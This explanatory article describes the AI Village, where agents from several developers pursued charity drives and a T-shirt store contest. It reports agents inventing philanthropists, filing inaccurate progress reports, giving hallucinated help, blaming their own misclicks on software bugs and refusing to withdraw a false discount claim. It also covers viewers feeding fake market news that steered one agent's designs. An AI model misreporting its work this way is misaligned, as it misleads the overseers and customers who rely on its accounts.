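# The AI Village: teams of different frontier models pursuing real-world goals

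## How the AI Village works

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents running on models from competing companies share a group chat and pursue goals in the real world, such as raising money for charity, selling merchandise or organising a park clean-up. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a click, a command or a message, and sees the result before choosing again. Each agent in the Village has its own computer with an internet connection. Sage, a small US nonprofit, has run the Village on weekdays since April 2025, at first under the name Agent Village, and anyone can watch the agents live or replay old sessions on its website.

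### Origin and purpose

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who pitched it to Sage in August 2024. According to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025), a staff account of the first goal, Kokotajlo imagined 100 agents, each with its own computer and its own goal, with the whole process streamed live. Sage tried the format on a smaller scale through AI Digest, its project that has published interactive AI explainers and demonstrations since October 2023. In its funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* (2025), AI Digest listed Adam Binksmith as director, Zak Miller as lead on the Village, and Tekofsky as the third member of the team.

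Four agents started on 2 April 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI. Staff sometimes give the start date as 1 April, but day 1 in their data is 2 April. The agents had to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. Human viewers could write in the agents' chat, and Binksmith, in *Introducing the AI Village* (2025), left open whether the viewers would help or hinder them.

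Kokotajlo, in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), calls the project "a qualitative benchmark". An ordinary benchmark gives a model a problem that someone has already narrowed so that a program can score it. The Village gives agents broader goals, such as raising money, and leaves them to work out that they need a fundraising page, which site to use and whom to tell. Agents may also recruit people to help, which most benchmarks do not allow. Kokotajlo also hoped that members of the public with no interest in benchmark scores would learn something from watching. Some readers of the pitch objected that AI companies could use a repeatable test like this to make their agents more capable. Kokotajlo regards that as the main way the Village could do net harm, but still gave the project $100,000.

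The Village is now also a research archive. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million computer actions with their screenshots. AI Digest warns researchers that agents misreport what they have done, so their accounts need checking against the screenshots. The summaries on AI Digest's public timeline, which a Claude model writes, also need checking. One of them gives attendance at the agents' 2025 park event as about 25, while the staff's figure is 23.

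### One agent's working cycle

The Village deliberately keeps its scaffold simple. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* (2025), Binksmith explained that the staff try not to get in the way of a model's abilities, since a structure that suited GPT-4o might hinder a stronger successor.

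*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes the cycle as of June 2026. The Village's server first assembles a prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. The prompt starts with the staff's description of the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. It then gives the agent's memory, which the agent wrote in earlier sessions. It ends with recent events: the latest chat messages, the agent's latest actions, and the thoughts the agent wrote out as it took them.

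The model responds to each prompt by choosing one tool from a menu. It can send a chat message, type text, click at given screen coordinates or run a command. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt. A computer session is a series of these turns aimed at a short goal, and the dataset's totals give an average of about 30 turns per session. One of the last sessions on AI Digest's page for *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* was for writing a farewell letter to the Village.

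A model can read only so much text at once, and a few hours of messages and screenshots would exceed the limit. After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages memory consolidation, in which the agent condenses its experience into notes that fit in the next prompt. The agent writes down everything it wants to keep from its current prompt, the server adds the note to the end of its memory, and a new session begins with the longer memory. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it in shorter form, and the scaffold rejects rewrites that are drastically short.

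Agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. An agent that has been in the Village for ten months starts a session with only the recent messages and its notes, so anything it left out of the notes is lost unless something brings it back. Binksmith mentions agents that dropped their Twitter accounts from their notes and never tweeted again. A search tool partly remedies this by letting an agent ask a question about a range of dates, which another AI answers after reading the full chat transcript for that period. Repeatedly rewriting its notes can also distort what an agent believes.

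The scaffold is nearly the same for every model, which makes comparisons between agents somewhat fairer. The exceptions are small. For instance, Gemini agents get extra reminders about clicking because they kept making the same mistakes.

### What the agents share

Agents in the same room read the same chat. Each has a Google Workspace account, so they can email one another and work on shared documents, and they keep their code in one GitHub organisation. Each agent works on its own Linux machine, and files it saves there stay there until it uploads or sends them. When Binksmith urged the early agents to use the chat instead of Google Docs, they started writing documents in LibreOffice on their own machines, where their teammates could not read them. Tekofsky reports that the first agents did not discover until day 35 that they had separate computers.

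Each agent also has a separate memory, and its prompt includes its own notes and thoughts but not those of other agents. It therefore knows about a teammate's work mostly from what the teammate has written. If one agent announces in the chat that it has sent an email, the others see the message but not that agent's screen. If they add the claim to their memories at the next consolidation, several agents will hold the same belief based on one message.

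### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Goals in summer 2026 ran under very different conditions from those in spring 2025. The table combines AI Digest's timeline with staff accounts, chiefly Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026). The most recent working hours come from an outside observer's essay, Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026).

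| Date | Agents | Hours per weekday | Human viewers in the main chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 18 August 2025 | 7 | 3 | No |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | No |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | No |
| Late August 2026 | 27 | 8 | No |

The head count in the last row comes from *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (2026), a staff post that also mentions 11 agents in a side Village open to humans. The 27 agents in the main Village each run for eight hours a day, for a total of 216 agent-hours a day, up from eight agent-hours a day at launch.

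At first the staff ran four models at a time and swapped in newer ones. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April 2025, o3 replaced o1 a day later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. Seven models worked on the first charity drive, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on it throughout. On 22 May o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini the next day. That left Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which competed in the merchandise-store goal that summer.

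From 18 August 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 joined, the staff mostly added models without removing old ones. Claude Opus 4 left on 8 September, however, and Grok 4, which could not use the tools, left on 29 October. The staff eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last of the four original models, left in February 2026.

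DeepSeek-V3.2, the first text-only agent, joined the Village in the last quarter of 2025. It cannot process screenshots, so it works entirely through typed commands, using a script for email, and sometimes has to ask another agent for help with a task that needs a mouse.

Closing the chat to viewers probably matters most for comparing the early goals. Tekofsky places the change midway through the store goal, which began on 26 June 2025, while Binksmith says more loosely that the chat was open from April to August. Before it closed, viewers got agents unstuck, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them, so people were in effect part of the team for the 2025 charity drive and park event, but not for later goals. The staff still post a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four steering messages a week.

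In 2025 the agents shared a single chat, but by June 2026 the staff usually split it into two rooms. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds all the others. The staff want to see how the newest models interact without being distracted by their weaker predecessors.

Some changes to the prompt are easy to overlook. Shortly after the park event of June 2025, Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the prompt did not remind agents of their goal, and that they had read it once, in the chat, and kept to it for 30 days. By June 2026 every prompt repeated the goal, so any agent that strayed from it did so despite the reminder. Over the winter of 2025–26 the staff also told agents not to send unsolicited messages to people, and by June 2026 agents needed approval before contacting a stranger. A fundraiser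 in 2026 therefore faced a restriction that the 2025 fundraiser had not. AI Digest publishes a dated log of changes to the scaffold so that researchers do not mistake a new instruction for a new behaviour.

### Mixed-model teams and teams of copies

A mixed-model team is a group of agents that run on models from more than one developer. In a team of copies, all the agents run on the same model, though their instructions and memories may differ. A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Models in the same family differ from one another but share much of their training.

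The Village team mixes models from different developers, but also includes several from the same developer. It opened with two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. Going by the arrivals and departures on AI Digest's timeline, four of the eight agents present on 22 October 2025 were Claudes. When two Claudes make the same mistake, the cause may be their training, or one may have read the other's message, and the chat log will often fit both explanations.

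The Village came closest to having a pair of copies when the staff ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, derived from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference in competence between the two. This is mildly reassuring about the Village's scaffold, but it is very little evidence of how a whole team of copies would behave.

The staff have no settled view on whether teams of similar models or mixed teams are better. In the 2025 interview, Binksmith said that to get things done they would probably choose four copies of Claude Opus 4, a judgement based on watching the agents when the Claudes were the most reliable of them. Tekofsky has since suggested a proper comparison as a project for research trainees. The project listing, MATS's *AI Village*, says that similar models may collaborate more easily, while different models might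 make up for one another's blind spots. Kozobarich considers mixed teams the more realistic case, and points out that some of the tools AI companies are building for teams of agents partly depend on every agent coming from one model family.

### Existence proofs and the limits of the design

Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs", meaning concrete examples of what agents can do with a great deal of autonomy. One example can refute a claim that something never happens. The 23 people who came to the park in June 2025 show that agents of that generation could bring about a public event with human help, but not how often such agents would succeed or why this attempt succeeded. Similarly, a single case of a false belief spreading through a team proves that this can happen, but not how often it does.

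The Village almost always runs a single persistent instance of each model, with one memory, so it is hard to tell whether a habit belongs to the model or is an accident of that instance's history. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which filled its memory with reports of software bugs during the store goal and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. A new instance of the same model might never have developed this habit.

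There is also only one Village, and the staff do not restart the same team from the same point to see whether events unfold the same way. Joel Becker, a grantmaker who has put more than $70,000 towards the project, complained in a comment on AI Digest's funding appeal that "the effective sample size is tiny".

The general-purpose scaffold may also hide abilities that a specialised one would bring out. An agent that struggles with Gmail's buttons might send email easily through a direct software connection. This most affected the models of early 2025, which were poor at using a mouse. Because the agents work together, a weak agent's mistake can waste hours of a strong one's time, so an agent's record in the Village doesn't measure what it could do alone. Tekofsky reports that in a few solo reruns, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

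Above all, the Village has no control group. No team of copies of one model has pursued the same goals alongside it with the same tools and hours, and the Village's own membership keeps changing. If a team of copies in another experiment does better or worse, the difference could come from the mix of models, but also from the task, the prompts, the generation of models or luck. Kozobarich likens the Village to a field site, and it shares a field site's selection problem. Binksmith says the staff can draw attention to only a fraction of the agents' output, and a great deal goes unnoticed.

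## How the agents divided the work: the charity drives of 2025 and 2026

The Village has run two charity drives, one in its first weeks and one around its first anniversary. Each time, about four agents from competing developers did most of the work and had to decide among themselves who would do what. The first drive raised $1,984, and the second raised $510, although its models were much more capable.

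### The 2025 drive

The agents chose their charity on the first day. Both Claudes and o1 consulted GiveWell, a US organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and AI Digest reports that they settled quickly on Helen Keller International. By the agents' figures, its vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500. GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund, but according to AI Digest's page for *GPT-4o*, it was busy trying to share a document while the others decided. The team later added the Malaria Consortium for donors in the EU. Claude Sonnet explained in *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* that these donors could not give to the first campaign because of restrictions on cross-border donations.

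Claude 3.7 Sonnet made most of what a donor would have seen. Tekofsky credits it with the first fundraising page on JustGiving, an active Twitter account, a public question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good cost-effectively. The tweets that drew the most response featured fictional mosquito executives panicking about malaria prevention.

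When the drive closed on 9 May, the agents reported in *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* (2025) that they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium. They had aimed for $7,000. The four agents each worked about 60 hours, so they raised roughly $8 per agent-hour.

AI Digest says this took 38 days, and Tekofsky says 30. AI Digest counts every calendar day from 2 April to 9 May, while Tekofsky counts only the days on which the agents ran. The period had only 28 weekdays, but the agents seem to have worked on a few weekend days early on, since AI Digest credits GPT-4o with 12 days in a fortnight that had ten weekdays. The two counts also explain why Tekofsky puts GPT-4.1's arrival on the 12th day and AI Digest's page for *GPT-4.1* puts it on day 14, and how a recap of 30 days can describe something that happened on day 35.

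### Planned roles and leftover roles

The staff gave the agents a goal but no roles. The closest the agents came to a plan was trying to split the social media platforms among themselves, with o1 taking Reddit. There, o1 meant to collect karma, the points users earn when others upvote their comments, and then use that standing to post about the fundraiser in suitable communities. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 got that far. GPT-4o also tried to use Reddit on several days but ran into network blocks.

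That left Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the only social media campaign that kept going. It ended up doing nearly all of the publicity, which might otherwise have been shared. GPT-4o wrote in its memory that the team was relying on platforms like Twitter because of technical trouble with Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became the team's main spokesman because the other channels had failed, not because the team had picked its best communicator.

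GPT-4o also got its role by default, becoming a helper mainly because it had not managed much else. It kept pausing itself, for reasons the staff could not work out, and was active for 18 hours in 12 days, compared with 30 hours in 13 days for o1. Between pauses, it checked donation totals, closed browser tabs and drafted a list of rewards for reaching milestones, such as a social media shout-out at $500.

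o1 did useful work when the task was to read and compare, as in the choice of charity. Sending things was harder. AI Digest's page for *o1* describes six days of attempts to email a single press release with an attachment. When Binksmith pressed it about fundraising strategy, o1 invented three philanthropists and a family foundation, and then declined to confirm who they were.

Its successor, o3, came closest to a specialty that worked. It later claimed to lead the team, but in the charity drive it mostly made images with Canva and ChatGPT, which it eventually got to its teammates. According to AI Digest's page for *o3*, it also set up a donation tracker and some online forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro found its role when the agents could not reliably share files through Google Drive. It sent the others a banner image through LimeWire, another file-sharing service. GPT-4.1 filed some inaccurate reports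 on what the other agents were doing and took on jobs that it then dropped, and the staff eventually asked it to go to sleep.

The agents rarely handed work to one another. AI Digest's tally of such requests shows o1 making one and receiving one during o1's two weeks, with none to or from GPT-4o. The tally may miss many requests, but it fits the rest of the record. Agents mostly announced what they were going to do. Some of these plans produced no results, and the rest made up the division of labour.

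### Duplicated trackers and unused documents

Nobody assigned tasks, so several agents often did the same one. Tekofsky singles out donation tracking. Part of the cause was technical, since an agent that gets a "Page Not Found" error when it opens a teammate's tracker has a reason to start its own. AI Digest reports that on the last day no one could open the coordination documents, and o3, the only agent that could still see its spreadsheets, copied updates into the chat by hand.

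The figures were still inconsistent after the extra checking. AI Digest's page for *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes the memory that agent had when it left the Village on 24 April. The memory lists $1,451 for one charity, $253 for the other and a combined total of $1,678, which is $26 too low. It also lists three supporters for the Malaria Consortium in one place and four in another. The agent had spent its last three computer sessions, all within about ten minutes, on final checks of the donations.

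Broken file sharing caused only some of the waste. Both Claudes tried to set up the JustGiving campaign at the same time, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. Three agents worked on the press release: o1 repeatedly failed to email it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said for days that it was about to format it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent one out. All of them could read the same chat, so they could have seen the overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet even remarked that it was repeating itself about the press release, but it kept doing so.

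The agents also produced documents that nobody needed. They spent so much time on Google Docs, progress trackers and reports of their insights that the staff had to urge them to do something else. GPT-4.1 wrote many documents that no one ever used. It is unclear how many unnecessary documents the team produced. One Claude-written summary on AI Digest's site gives about 47 for the whole team, while another gives about 73 documents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

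Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, had the same weakness. AI Digest reports that it spent three computer sessions planning Twitter updates before it posted any. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors with a made-up address, until a human pointed out that the address wasn't real and debugging wouldn't help.

### The 2026 drive

Twelve agents were in the Village when the second drive began in April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro at first presented the drive as the work of all twelve, but on 10 April, in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026), it named a team of four: itself, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other agents spent those weeks in a separate room, playing a role-playing game that the Village had built. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined the fundraisers towards the end.

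The agents chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.6 opened the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), which raised $505 toward a goal of $5,000. Another $5 came through MSF's own donation site, as gemini-3-1-pro mentioned in *1 HOUR WARNING*. The total was $510 from 17 donors.

The team produced far more material than its predecessor had. AI Digest lists a 29-page campaign website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock at $500 in donations. Gemini offered code reviews in exchange for donations.

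The agents again divided the work by platform, and this time they kept to the division. According to gemini-3-1-pro's *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026), GPT-5.4 took X (formerly Twitter), Gemini wrote on Dev.to, a site for programmers, and Claude Opus 4.6 worked on ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents. These channels brought in few people. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 177 within three weeks of the 2025 launch.

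The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. The extreme case was Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a site with 37 writers (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). After Claude Opus 4.7 joined, it published six essays on the same site, then another in which it admitted that the donation total had not changed in seven hours.

GPT-5.4 kept busy by monitoring the Village through repeated searches of its history. Tekofsky compares this to refreshing a mailbox so that no one assigns you new tasks. AI Digest's page for *GPT-5.4* gives a more favorable account, saying that the agent re-checked the donation channels before every claim about them. Both descriptions may be right, but the checks missed the drive's biggest factual error. The agents believed that the 2025 team had raised $232, a figure they had found on one agent's page,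 and on 10 April they celebrated beating it. The true total should have been in the history that GPT-5.4 kept searching, but the agents did not learn of the mistake until Binksmith corrected them on 14 April.

People still took part in the work. A supporter who goes by Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it could not do. The same person suggested building a game, and objected that the site's thank-you generator felt like lying because the agents had not written the messages. The agents made fixes within minutes. They were much better at acting on a person's specific request than at guessing what might persuade someone to donate.

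### Why the second drive raised less

Several conditions changed between the two drives.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers in the agents' chat | Yes | No |
| Contact with strangers | Allowed | Only with staff approval |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

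Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along in 2026. Viewers of the Village were the main source of donations in 2025, and the staff had since closed the agents' chat to them. Donors' messages support the claim about who gave in 2025. One wrote "Good job Claude!", which sounds like a message to an agent the donor had been watching. Many of the 2026 donors also wrote to encourage the agents or congratulate them on their anniversary, so a good part of the money came from fans in both years.

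The number of donors fell by about a third, from 26 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but the average gift fell by about 60%, which accounts for more of the drop in the total. A smaller audience would mainly mean fewer donors, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Perhaps people give more to agents they have talked to, or a few generous people happened to be watching in April 2025. With so few donors, either could explain the smaller average gift.

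Tekofsky also thinks the novelty had worn off, now that people use AI agents at work. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because the novelty faded during the same year that the chat closed. Only a second drive with an open chat could have separated the two effects.

The change of audience is better supported by evidence and had two causes. One was habit. AI Digest records that shortly before the drive the agents had spent a week trying to contact AI agents outside the Village, and Tekofsky says they continued in that spirit. The other was the staff's rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. Gemini gave that rule as its reason for concentrating on sites that welcome AIs, and it cancelled a campaign on IndieHackers, a site for small entrepreneurs, because of it. When the staff introduced a tool for requesting approval, a bug lost the first day's requests. An agent's account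 of its own motives is weak evidence, but the rule did exist and would have pushed any fundraiser toward an AI audience.

AI agents do not usually have money, which largely explains why nearly 190,000 comments brought in so few donors. Still, at least one of the 17 donors, and probably two, came through the agents' dealings with other AIs. One donation came jointly from a person named Evan and his own Claude Opus 4.6, who had met the Village's agents during the earlier outreach goal. AI Digest reports that another donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

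The choice of charity may also have mattered, though Tekofsky does not mention it. The 2025 team chose its charities from GiveWell's recommendations, which carry weight on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2026 team also posted there, but was raising money for MSF. One reader told Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and its teammates that their comments might be spam, and that they had not made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Other readers downvoted the progress reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted in the same thread.

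The amount raised depends on who is watching, how much they can give and whom the agents may contact, and all of these changed along with the models. The results therefore don't show that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, and Tekofsky rejects that conclusion outright.

The first drive also gives some reason not to judge the agents' ability by the totals. In mid-April o1 recorded $400 raised so far. By 23 April Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures came to about $1,700, so roughly two-thirds of all the money arrived in little more than a week. The staff then replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and over the remaining two weeks or so the total rose by only about $300. The Helen Keller page gained one supporter and $30. Donations probably slowed because most of the people who were going to give had already done so, not because Gemini hurt the campaign.

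### One strong agent or a useful mixture?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have done most of the essential work in the 2025 drive. Without it, there might have been no donation page, Twitter account or press release, all of which would have existed without o3's images and o1's charity research. Tekofsky calls it "unambiguously our top performer", and the later reruns with a single agent support this reading.

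Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the most time because it was the only agent present throughout. It kept its accounts and memory, while each newcomer had to start without them. These advantages must explain some of its lead over the others, but they cannot explain the gap between the two Claudes, which started together with the same tools and tried many of the same things. Because that gap appeared within a single model family, it is not evidence for or against mixing models from different developers.

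For mixing to count as a gain, an agent from one developer would have to do something useful that its teammates from another could not, and the team would have to use it. Gemini's LimeWire workaround is the best candidate from 2025, since every agent had been struggling with file sharing and only Gemini found a way round the problem. But the workaround was used to share only one banner image, and a second copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have stumbled on it too. The reverse possibility is just as hard to assess. The two Claudes both refused to tick boxes confirming that they were not robots, and a team of copies would presumably have done the same.

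In 2026 the work was spread more evenly, though Claude Opus 4.6 made both the donation page and a promotional video. The models had recognisably different habits, with Opus writing enormous amounts of text and GPT-5.4 checking things, but there is no sign that these habits complemented each other. GPT-5.4's checking did not stop Opus from writing to an audience that could hardly donate, and nobody redirected Opus's writing to people until humans complained.

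Kimi K2.6, the first model from a fourth developer, joined in the last days of the drive. Tekofsky reports that it spammed the agents' message boards and then waited, achieving nothing notable "except possibly picking up every bad habit in the group". A few days of one model's behaviour is weak evidence, but it suggests that adding a different model may not add a different approach for long, since a newcomer that reads the same chat as the other agents may start to copy them.

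## What changed when the agents competed: the merchandise stores of 2025

In summer 2025, the Village's four agents, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each opened an online shop and competed to make the most profit. They still shared a chat during the contest, which ran from 26 June to 16 July for a total of 31 hours by AI Digest's count.

The agents sold print-on-demand goods, mainly T-shirts and stickers. A seller uploads a design to a company such as Printful, which makes an item only when someone orders it, so the agents needed no stock. The company charges the seller a base cost per item, and the seller keeps whatever the customer pays above that. The agents had no money for advertising, though this became explicit only about a week in. Binksmith let them use his personal details for the sign-up steps that required a human.

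### The result

Binksmith went through the agents' Printful accounts and posted the final figures in the chat. The message appears in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). The last column of the table shows what the agents believed. It draws on that message, the Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the staff added fact-checking notes.

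| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | About 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | None |

Together the stores made a profit of $255 on sales of $979. Opus won because it had three times as many orders as Sonnet, although it earned about $5 per order and Sonnet earned $8.50.

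Three of the four agents were wrong about their own sales. Opus had misread its dashboard, an honest mistake as far as the staff could tell, and o3 and Gemini had probably not looked at their order pages for a while. Binksmith writes in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that agents seem to hallucinate success much more often than failure. Here, two of the three underestimated their sales, perhaps because an agent that never opens its order page has no reason to think anyone has bought anything.

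The agents' mistakes also appeared in the public record. AI Digest's summary reports 40 orders for Opus, no sales for o3, and no products ever listed by Gemini. The staff's figures contradict all three claims.

### Four stores

Both Claudes went straight to Printful. When CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) blocked them, they asked viewers in the chat to solve the puzzles, and viewers did. Opus then spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that would not respond. It searched the browser's developer console and tried other platforms before a viewer called paleink explained that the store's name was too long. Under the shorter name "AIV Store", the store was open by 30 June and sold some stickers the same day.

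Opus did most of its marketing through more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without verifying an email address. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, it first promoted milestones, such as the chance to be order number 20, then discount codes, and finally a "mystery discount". For several days it also wrote as a cackling "dark overlord", a role a viewer had suggested, until Binksmith asked it to stop.

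In one of the articles, Opus reported an evening rush hour, with 47% of orders arriving between 5:42 and 7:51 pm. At the time, the Village ran from 11 am to 1 pm in California, which is 6 to 8 pm UTC. If Opus was reading its order times in UTC, the rush roughly matched the hours when people were watching it. Opus also complained of a 72-hour "weekend drought", and the Village does not run at weekends. Opus's counts were unreliable, so the pattern may mean little, but it fits Tekofsky's remark that the Village's viewers were often its customers. It is hard to tell whether Opus sold more because it wrote more or because viewers enjoyed the show.

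Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold designs on Japanese themes, with T-shirts at $14.99. Much of its publicity reached nobody, because it emailed influencers at a nonexistent domain and its Google Ads campaign never started. Its average order brought in almost $25, and it made more on each order than any of its rivals, although AI Digest describes its approach as discount warfare. Either people bought several things at once or the $14.99 T-shirts were a small part of the business.

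o3 started with Redbubble, a competitor of Printful, and got stuck on a CAPTCHA that wanted it to find a toy airplane. Binksmith reports that for the first few days it did not create a store at all. It gave the other agents technical support, most of it hallucinated, until the staff reminded it of the goal. AI Digest puts the store's opening at around day 98, which left o3 about a week to sell. Reddit's automatic moderator removed its posts, and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, locked it out. On the last day o3 tried to order something from its own store, presumably so as not to finish on zero, and could not get the payment details in before the deadline. It already had eight orders, or would soon have them.

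Gemini compared two suppliers carefully, chose Printful, and then struggled to log in. It came to believe that it was trapped, and reported that a series of software bugs had kept it from listing a T-shirt until the day before the deadline. The staff's notes show that its store was up 13 days before the end, that the T-shirt was on sale for five days, and that most of the bugs were Gemini's own misclicks.

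The ranking looks less decisive when orders are divided by the number of days each store had something to sell. Opus took about one and a half orders a day, o3 about one, and Gemini slightly less than one. Sonnet, which came second, was probably the slowest. These rates are rough because the order counts are tiny, and o3's opening date comes from a summary with several known errors. Still, a good part of Opus's lead over o3 and Gemini seems to come from opening earlier.

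Opening a store early depended heavily on being able to use a mouse. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution, just as the contest was starting, that Claude models were good at judging where on the screen to click, probably because Anthropic had trained them for it. The other models could call a tool that returned a button's coordinates. On 10 July Zak Miller found that Gemini was using this tool incorrectly and so clicking on the wrong things. Gemini's T-shirt went on sale at about that time. Both Claudes finished ahead of both non-Claudes, but that could reflect skill at clicking as much as talent for business.

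The staff also closed the chat to viewers partway through, to see which strategies the agents would adopt without advice. By then, people had helped the Claudes with their CAPTCHAs and Opus with its store name. o3, which opened its store last, had to do most of its set-up and all of its selling without being able to ask viewers for help.

### The T-shirts that came in one size

The staff reopened the chat on 16 July, after announcing the result, and customers soon complained that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. One viewer had bought an extra small that they couldn't wear, because the shop offered nothing else. Sellers on Printful have to click each size, from XS to 5XL, when they create a product, and the agents had not understood this.

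Repairing it took much of the next two days. Opus announced that it had fixed its shirt, then learned from a viewer that the shirt now came only in 5XL. The form had also set a different price for each size, from $32 for a small to $36 for the largest. Opus set every size to $20 after someone in the chat told it which column to edit. Gemini reported a broken "Continue" button to the staff's help address, and paleink worked out that Gemini was trying to price shirts below Printful's base cost, which the site does not allow.

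The fault must have reduced sales, though nobody knows by how much. It is also relevant to the case for mixed teams, because agents from three developers had used the same supplier for weeks and none had warned the others about the sizes. The agents had good reason to inspect their rivals' shops, but they weren't customers and never wore the shirts. The people who did notice the fault had no chat to report it in until the contest ended.

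### Checking a rival and helping a rival

The contest did lead to one real case of an agent checking another's claims. Opus had noticed some odd prices and concluded that its customers were getting an unexplained 38.5% discount. It wrote several articles about the discount, and in one of them claimed nine orders in an hour. On 14 July, o3 went to Opus's store, took a product as far as the checkout and found no such discount. It then published an article on Telegraph titled "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount".

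In the 2025 charity drive, people spotted the made-up donor address and questioned the invented philanthropists. Here, o3 checked Opus's claim itself by going to the checkout page. It stood to gain from doing so, since a false discount might draw customers away from its own store. Rivalry is a plausible reason for the check, but one episode isn't enough to show that o3 would have let the claim pass in a joint project.

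The same episode also suggests the limits of such checking. o3 could test the discount because anyone can open a shop's checkout, but it could not see Opus's dashboard, so Opus's inflated order count stood until Binksmith looked at the accounts. Competition did not make o3 more careful about its own store either, and it never found its own eight orders. Opus did not withdraw the claim, and wrote about the exposé as though it added to the mystery. Accepting the correction would have meant giving up a sales pitch. A teammate with a shared total to protect might have had more reason to accept it.

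Apart from that one article, the agents competed gently. In the first week they wrote troubleshooting guides and kept shared folders. After the rules made clear that each agent was competing alone, they turned to marketing but, according to AI Digest, kept giving one another technical fixes. This may have been a habit from their earlier goals, which they had worked on together. Developers also train these models to be helpful, and a chat message about winning may do little to override that training.

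Much of the help the agents gave each other was not useful. o3 made up most of its technical support, and Tekofsky reports that Gemini's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. The fixes that clearly worked (for the store name, Gemini's clicking and the prices) came from people. So the agents' generosity probably did little to even out the contest, and it also helped spread bad advice.

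### Squirrels, bears and goldfish

On the second day of the contest, a group of viewers began posting invented market news under names such as BearSquirrel, POTUS_live and SEC Squirrel. They wrote that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, then that it had fallen and Japanese bears were rising, helped by a 35% subsidy the president had decreed. Other posts claimed that goldfish had gained 9,872% and that the EU had banned squirrel merchandise after an eavesdropping scandal.

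Gemini had planned a T-shirt with a neural network opening like a flower, but it dropped the idea and designed a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It wrote afterwards that adapting to "clear market demand" had been the only logical move. When the goldfish news arrived, Gemini stayed with the bears, reasoning that they had the subsidy.

AI Digest wrote in its summary that the agents generally believed the news, and it credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "Squirrel Squad" shirt. But in a caption to Gemini's account, AI Digest's staff wrote that only Gemini followed through and sold something based on the trends. So the trick changed the stock of only one store, though it fooled more than one agent for a while if the summary is right.

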